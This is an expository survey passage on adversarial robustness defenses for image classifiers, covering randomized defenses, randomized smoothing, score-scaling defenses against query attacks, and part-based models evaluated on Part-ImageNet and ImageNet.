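"Ensemble everything everywhere," a 2024 defense, makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. It seemed promising partly because attacks on it produced recognizable features of the attacker's target class, as they often do with robust models. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested it at 8/255 on 100 images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Accuracy was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, but only 11% and 14% under an adaptive attack.

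Randomness was only part of what made the defense hard to attack. On CIFAR-10, 500 steps of ordinary PGD lowered accuracy to 54%. Attacking a copy of the model that averaged the layers' predictions lowered it to 33%. This was the largest single improvement, because the defense's more elaborate rule for combining predictions made the gradients less useful. Adding EoT lowered accuracy to 28%, and more steps, more draws and a different loss lowered it further. The first version of this evaluation had a bug that let the attack exceed its budget up to tenfold. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, found the bug, and Zhang and colleagues corrected their results.

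DRIFT, a 2025 defense by Guesmi and Shafique, replaces BaRT's hand-picked transformations with four small trained filters. Its training penalizes filters whose gradients point in similar directions, so that an attacker who averages the gradients learns little. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, adaptive attacks left BaRT with 0% to 11% accuracy, depending on the network and the attack. DRIFT kept 48% to 57% under PGD with EoT. The paper highlights 60% on one network under an attack that adds BPDA, but the same network scores 54% without BPDA. DRIFT's filters have exact gradients, so BPDA only makes the attack less accurate, as it also did in BaRT's original evaluation.

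Even the lower figures may overstate robustness. Conflicting gradients make EoT less effective even when adversarial examples still exist. The attacks also ran for only 40 steps, and in the 2022 retest weak and strong attacks gave almost the same results at 50 steps. Guesmi and Shafique checked that DRIFT's gradients are accurate and that its loss surface is smooth, which rules out some kinds of obfuscation but doesn't establish that 40 steps were enough.

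A defense from September 2026 has a similar problem. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built a network from units that behave like coupled oscillators and start in random states. They report 76.6% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which is higher than the best RobustBench models, although the tests differ. Their main test was AutoAttack's mode for randomized models, combined with EoT. In the 2022 retest, the retested defense kept 88.6% accuracy on Imagenette under that mode, but only 6.3% under Sitawarin and colleagues' own attack.

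Habibi and colleagues also tried adversarial images made for an ordinary network, which requires no access to the defense's gradients. Accuracy fell to 70.6%. This attack lowered accuracy more than one that used the gradients, which is one of the warning signs Athalye and colleagues listed in 2018. Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further. They also trained a version without randomness, with some other settings changed, and it scored 76.8%. If randomness contributes so little, researchers could remove it and run the standard AutoAttack, much as Lucas and colleagues argued in 2023.

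### Where randomness does help

The best case for randomness is randomized smoothing, because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. A small change to an image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class gets a share $p$ of the votes, with $p$ above one half. Then no change smaller than

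$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can overturn the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius $r$ is about 1.16. In practice the defender estimates $p$ from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

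The guarantee holds even against an attacker with full knowledge of the model and unlimited computing power, but the guaranteed radii are small. Guesmi and Shafique list a smoothed ImageNet network that is provably right on 56% of images at a radius of 0.5 and on 20% at a radius of 3. A photograph of the usual size has about 150,000 color values. Spread evenly over them, a change of size 0.5 moves each value by a third of one brightness level out of 255, and a change of size 3 moves each by about two levels. An attacker who can move each value by four levels (a budget of 4/255) can make a change of size 6.

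Even in smoothing, randomness may contribute more to the proof of robustness than to the robustness itself. Lucas and colleagues found that smoothing with fixed noise resisted PGD as well as smoothing with fresh noise once each prediction combined about five noisy copies of the image. They attribute the robustness to averaging over nearby images.

Randomness can also hinder an attacker who sees only a model's outputs, as a customer of an online service would. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply all of a model's logits by a new random factor at each query. The top class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't fall, but the attacker can no longer tell whether a small change to the image has lowered the correct class's score. They allowed 10,000 queries per image and perturbations of up to 12.75/255. On one CIFAR-10 network, the defense cut the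 success rate of Square, an attack that tries random square patches, from 100% to 43%.

This attacker knows how the defense works but not the factors it draws. Averaging ten queries per step raised the attacker's success rate from 36% to 43% in a shorter test with a wide range of factors, and from 40% to 55% with a narrow range. An attacker may also be able to get around the defense without averaging. If the logits of three classes are 6, 4 and 1, the top class's margins over the other two are 2 and 5. Any scaling factor multiplies both margins and leaves their ratio at 0.4, so an attacker could use such ratios instead of the raw scores.

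Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that a determined attacker can average out randomness or make more queries. They instead propose a deterministic defense that adjusts the scores so that the attacker infers a misleading gradient from them. Like random logit scaling, which one of them also worked on, it leaves the top class unchanged, so it offers little protection against attacks that use only the predicted label. Those attacks usually need many more queries.

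## The 2023 part-based model and its test on ImageNet

The part-based model uses adversarial training without randomness. Sitawarin and colleagues added part annotations to the training images because larger training sets were bringing diminishing gains, and they wanted to get more out of each image. An ordinary label identifies only what a photograph shows, such as a bird. A part annotation also marks which pixels belong to the head, the body and so on, in effect labeling each of about 50,000 pixels. Sitawarin and colleagues hypothesized that the network would then rely more on overall shape and less on fine texture, and that an attacker would find shape harder to alter.

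### How the model works

The model has two stages. A segmenter gives every pixel a score for each of $K$ parts and for the background. A tiny classifier then names the object from these scores alone, without access to the image:

$$f(x) = f_{\mathrm{cls}}\big(f_{\mathrm{seg}}(x)\big)$$

The segmenter is DeepLabv3+, a standard design, built around the same ResNet-50 network used as the baseline. The whole model has 26.7 million weights and the baseline has 25.6 million, so size doesn't explain the differences between them. Each part label belongs to one kind of object, so a bird's head and a four-legged animal's head count as different parts. A correct part map therefore nearly determines the object's class, and an attacker has to fool the segmenter.

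Sitawarin and colleagues built four versions of the classifier and concentrated on two. The downsampled version converts the scores at each pixel into shares between 0 and 1, so that a few pixels with very large scores can't outweigh the rest. It then averages the shares over a 4×4 grid and passes the result to a three-layer network.

The bounding-box version reduces each part to five numbers: a confidence score, the two coordinates of its center, and its vertical and horizontal spread. If $p(h)$ is the share of the part that lies in row $h$, the vertical center and spread are

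$$c = \sum_h p(h)\,h, \qquad s = \sqrt{\sum_h p(h)\,(h-c)^2}$$

For example, if a quarter of a part lies in row 10, half in row 11 and a quarter in row 12, its center is 11 and its spread is about 0.7. Every step in both versions has an exact gradient, as recommended for random transformations in the 2022 retest.

The two stages train together on a weighted sum of two losses, one for the class $y$ and one for the hand-drawn part map $M$:

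$$L = (1-c_{\mathrm{seg}})\,L_{\mathrm{cls}}(x^*, y) + c_{\mathrm{seg}}\,L_{\mathrm{seg}}(x^*, M)$$

Here $x^*$ is an attacked image, produced by ten steps of PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack is designed only to change the class, but the segmenter is trained to produce the correct map on the attacked image too. For TRADES, Sitawarin and colleagues computed the classification loss on the clean image and added the usual second term, weighted by $\beta$.

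### Results on three small datasets

Sitawarin and colleagues used three datasets instead of CIFAR-10, which has no part annotations and whose images they considered too small to be useful in practice. Part-ImageNet has 24,095 photographs from 158 ImageNet classes, merged into 11 broad groups such as "quadruped" and "reptile." From the dashboard-camera pictures in Cityscapes, they cropped 29,728 people and vehicles for the model to tell apart. PASCAL-Part supplied 3,662 pictures of airplanes, birds, cars, cats and dogs. Each cell in the table below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

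| Training and model | Part-ImageNet | Cityscapes | PASCAL-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ResNet-50 | 74.7% / 37.7% | 79.5% / 68.4% | 47.1% / 37.8% |
| PGD, downsampled | 85.6% / 39.4% | 94.8% / 70.2% | 49.6% / 38.5% |
| PGD, bounding-box | 86.5% / 39.2% | 94.2% / 69.9% | 52.2% / 38.5% |
| TRADES, ResNet-50 | 90.6% / 7.7% | 96.7% / 52.5% | 80.2% / 12.6% |
| TRADES, downsampled | 90.9% / 19.8% | 97.1% / 62.5% | 83.1% / 29.9% |
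| TRADES, bounding-box | 90.8% / 24.1% | 97.1% / 63.0% | 88.5% / 29.5% |

In the table's PGD rows, Sitawarin and colleagues chose part models whose adversarial accuracy was close to the baseline's, so the part models' advantage appears as higher clean accuracy. In the TRADES rows, they matched clean accuracy instead, so the advantage appears as higher adversarial accuracy.

How large the gain looks depends on where along the trade-off one compares the models. The paper's introduction promises more than ten points of extra adversarial accuracy on Part-ImageNet at any level of clean accuracy. Its appendix lists the TRADES runs one by one, and pairing those with nearly equal clean accuracy gives a less uniform picture:

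| Clean accuracy | ResNet-50, attacked | Downsampled, attacked | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 91% | 7.7% | 19.8% | 12.1 |
| 89.6% | 13.0% | 30.6% | 17.6 |
| 88.7% | 18.2% | 33.0% | 14.8 |
| about 85% | 27.5% | 37.2% | 9.7 |
| 83.4% | 31.2% | 38.0% | 6.8 |

The part model's lead is largest where the baseline has little robustness. A developer who expected attacks would be unlikely to choose a network that fails on 92% of attacked images, and would probably choose one near the bottom of the table, where the part model leads by seven to ten points. That is still a substantial gain for a model of the same size.

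The choice of baseline also affects the comparison. Sitawarin and colleagues repeated the PGD comparison with two other networks. An ordinary EfficientNet-B4 reached 83.1% clean accuracy without any part labels, most of the way from ResNet-50's 74.7% to the downsampled model's 85.6%. Its adversarial accuracy, 37.1%, was no better than ResNet-50's. Part labels also helped EfficientNet-B4, raising its clean accuracy to 88.4% and its adversarial accuracy to 41.4%.

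### What the part labels contribute

Recognizing objects by their parts is no protection in itself. Without adversarial training, the two part models score above 95% on clean Part-ImageNet images and 0% under AutoAttack, just as ResNet-50 does. To find out what the labels add to adversarial training, Sitawarin and colleagues trained the downsampled model with different kinds:

| Labels besides the class | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
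|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9% | 39.6% |
| Outline of the whole object | 83.5% | 39.2% |
| A box around each part | 84.1% | 39.7% |
| Outline of each part | 85.6% | 39.4% |

With PGD training, the part labels improve clean accuracy but hardly change adversarial accuracy, and the small gain in adversarial accuracy over ResNet-50 comes from the architecture. The title *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* is still defensible, because TRADES lets a developer trade the extra clean accuracy for robustness. But the team compared the effects of the labels and the architecture only with PGD, so the comparison doesn't show how much the labels contribute to the model's advantage with TRADES.

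Labeling the object's parts seems to matter less than outlining the whole object. The outline accounts for 6.6 points of the 8.7-point gain in clean accuracy, so most of the benefit comes from showing the network which pixels belong to the object.

A third version, in which the classifier uses the segmenter's internal features instead of its finished part map, was about as accurate, with 86.1% clean and 38.9% adversarial accuracy. Sitawarin and colleagues had also wanted the classifier to use each part's location, but shrinking the 4×4 grid to a single cell, which leaves only the total amount of each part, made no difference. The part labels appear to help mainly by shaping what the segmenter learns.

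*Feature Averaging* (2024) offers a possible reason, arguing that gradient descent tends to produce neurons that blend several features and that an attacker can exploit the blend. In its theory and experiments, finer-grained labels improve robust classification, and it cites the part-based results as consistent with this.

Sitawarin and colleagues tested their original hypothesis, which was about shape, separately on networks without adversarial training. They trained ten networks of each design. The bounding-box model scored 85.8% on images with noise, blur, simulated weather and other corruptions, compared with 82.3% for ResNet-50. It scored 65.1% against 58.6% on objects pasted onto backgrounds from other classes, and 45.7% against 40.6% on pictures repainted with misleading textures. The part models were also about one percentage point more accurate on clean images, and accuracy on all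 three tests tends to rise with clean accuracy, so a little of the gain may be unrelated to shape.

### Labels or more data

Sitawarin and colleagues call the cost of part labels the main limitation of their approach. Their cheapest remedy was to have a network do most of the labeling. They trained a segmenter on about 2,000 hand-labeled images, a tenth of the training set, and used it to draw part maps for the other 18,000. A part model trained on both sets of maps reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 39.8% adversarial accuracy, practically the same as with only hand-drawn maps. When the other 18,000 images had no part maps, clean accuracy was only 78.7%.

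They also doubled the training set to 40,000 images without adding hand-drawn maps, which allows a rough comparison between adding images and adding part labels. Doubling the images raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.0 points on clean images and 4.2 under attack. Adding machine-drawn part labels to the original 20,000 images raised accuracy by 10.2 and 2.1 points, although that also involved changing the architecture. So extra images did more for adversarial accuracy, and part labels did more for clean accuracy. Combining the two improved both figures further, with the part model reaching 87.1% on clean images and 44.5% under attack. Sitawarin and colleagues leave open which is the less expensive way to improve robustness.

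### Checks against false robustness

Nicholas Carlini and Wagner, two of the paper's five authors, had worked on the 2018 study of obfuscated gradients. The team checked for two of that study's warning signs and found neither. Raising the attack budget from 8/255 to 32/255 lowered the downsampled model's accuracy on Part-ImageNet from 39.4% to 1.1%. RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, left accuracy at 71.0%, while PGD left it at 45.4%.

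Sitawarin and colleagues also tested whether targeting the segmenter would make attacks stronger. Adding the segmentation loss to the objective weakened the attack. They then tried two-step attacks, which first distort the part map and then try to change the predicted class. The best of these cut the bounding-box model's accuracy on Part-ImageNet to 43.3%, slightly lower than PGD's 45.7% but higher than AutoAttack's 39.2%.

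The Cityscapes figures come from a weaker test. One of AutoAttack's losses needs at least four classes and Cityscapes has two, so the team dropped the targeted attacks and used three of the remaining kinds.

### ROCK, a model with hand-written rules

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) at Tsinghua University developed a similar idea at the same time in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, basing it on a psychological theory that people recognize objects by their components. Their model, ROCK, also segments an image into parts, but it replaces the tiny classifier with rules such as "a bird's torso connects to its head." For each candidate class, ROCK keeps the largest connected patch of each part and checks which patches touch. It then adds up the segmenter's confidence over the pairs that match a rule, giving more weight to connections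 that are common in the training images, and predicts the class with the highest total.

Trained with the strongest recipe the group tried on both models, ROCK had 17.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on 125 Part-ImageNet classes, compared with 11.5% for ResNet-50. A larger ordinary network reached 14.2%.

Checking whether two patches touch has no useful gradient, so Li and colleagues designed five adaptive attacks to get around this and gave AutoAttack the gradient from the strongest. In an experiment on the model's components, without adversarial training, part segmentation alone kept 19.4% accuracy on a version of PASCAL-Part with a budget of 1/255, and adding the rules raised this to 27.5%. The largest improvement came from the step that blocks gradients, which gives some cause for doubt about the measured robustness. But attacks that need no gradients also had less success against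 ROCK than against ordinary networks, so the gain is probably at least partly real. Xiao Li, the first author, and coauthors later acknowledged that the step may have led to an overestimate.

### The test on ImageNet

The later paper, *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), addressed a more basic objection to both models. The group pointed out that 118 of Part-ImageNet's 158 classes are animals, that its creators chose classes whose parts are easy to segment, and that Sitawarin and colleagues had sorted the images into only 11 groups. Nobody could compare the results with those of robust models trained on the full ImageNet.

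The group therefore labeled parts for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 100 images per class. The extended version, *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reports that 50 annotators spent about 8,000 hours in total, or roughly five minutes on each of the 91,000 newly labeled images. To decide what parts many of the objects had, the group used lists from the Wikidata knowledge base where it could and otherwise asked volunteers. It treated a flatworm as a single part. A segmentation network then labeled the rest of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, much as in the 2023 experiment with machine-drawn labels.

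With more than 3,300 kinds of parts, the two-stage design becomes unwieldy. The group's version has 60.9 million weights, over twice as many as ResNet-50. Their MPM design drops the second stage and adds small side branches to an ordinary ResNet-50. These branches predict the part map from the network's internal features at three resolutions. They exist only during training, so the finished model is no larger than the baseline. All the models below had PGD adversarial training with a budget of 4/255.

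| Model | Clean accuracy | Attacked, 4/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no part labels | 67.1% | 38.1% | 12.6% |
| Two-stage part model | 67.3% | 38.7% | 13.0% |
| MPM | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% |

On ImageNet, the two-stage model is ahead by 0.2 points on clean images and 0.6 under attack. Li and colleagues tested 10,000 images and report a margin of error below 0.5 points, but that applies to the average over four kinds of attack. For a single accuracy near 38%, a sample of that size gives a margin of about 0.95 points. The gaps are somewhat more certain than that because every model was tested on the same images, but the two-stage model's lead could easily be chance. MPM's lead is firmer, with an average accuracy of 20.8% over the four attacks compared with 19.3% for the baseline. It gains most on a type of attack it was not trained on.

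The margin of error accounts for the choice of test images but not for variation between training runs. Three variants of MPM with fewer resolutions or connections scored 36.9% to 37.1% at 4/255, below the network with no part labels. Part labels evidently don't help every network design on ImageNet. The group also gained more from improving the ordinary training recipe than from the labels. Their baseline's average over the four attacks is 2.2 points above that of the best earlier ResNet-50, and MPM adds another 1.5.

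Li and colleagues also ran MPM on the 11 groups from the 2023 paper. Trained with a budget of 8/255, it reached 91.4% clean accuracy and 43.7% adversarial accuracy, compared with 85.6% and 39.4% for the 2023 paper's downsampled model. They warn that the two models had different training data and that the results are "not directly comparable." MPM was trained on all of ImageNet, and the 2023 model on about 20,000 images.

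The gain in clean accuracy mostly disappeared on ImageNet. With PGD training, the 2023 part models had gained only about 1.5 points under attack on Part-ImageNet, but 11 or 12 on clean images. One explanation is that part labels help most when images are scarce. Another is that labels for 11 broad groups give a network very little information, so any extra detail helps, while 1,000 narrow classes already force it to learn fine distinctions. On Tiny-ImageNet, which falls between the two datasets with 200 classes and 100,000 training images, MPM gained only about one point on both clean and attacked images.

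*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) found a similar dependence on the task in concept bottlenecks, which classify images from human-readable attributes instead of parts. Comparing the same two models on the same dataset led to opposite conclusions about robustness when the task setting changed. A direct test for part models would be to train ResNet-50 on Part-ImageNet's 158 original classes and merge its predictions into the 11 groups afterward. If that closed most of the gap, finer class labels, which ImageNet already has, would provide much of the benefit of part labels without extra annotation.
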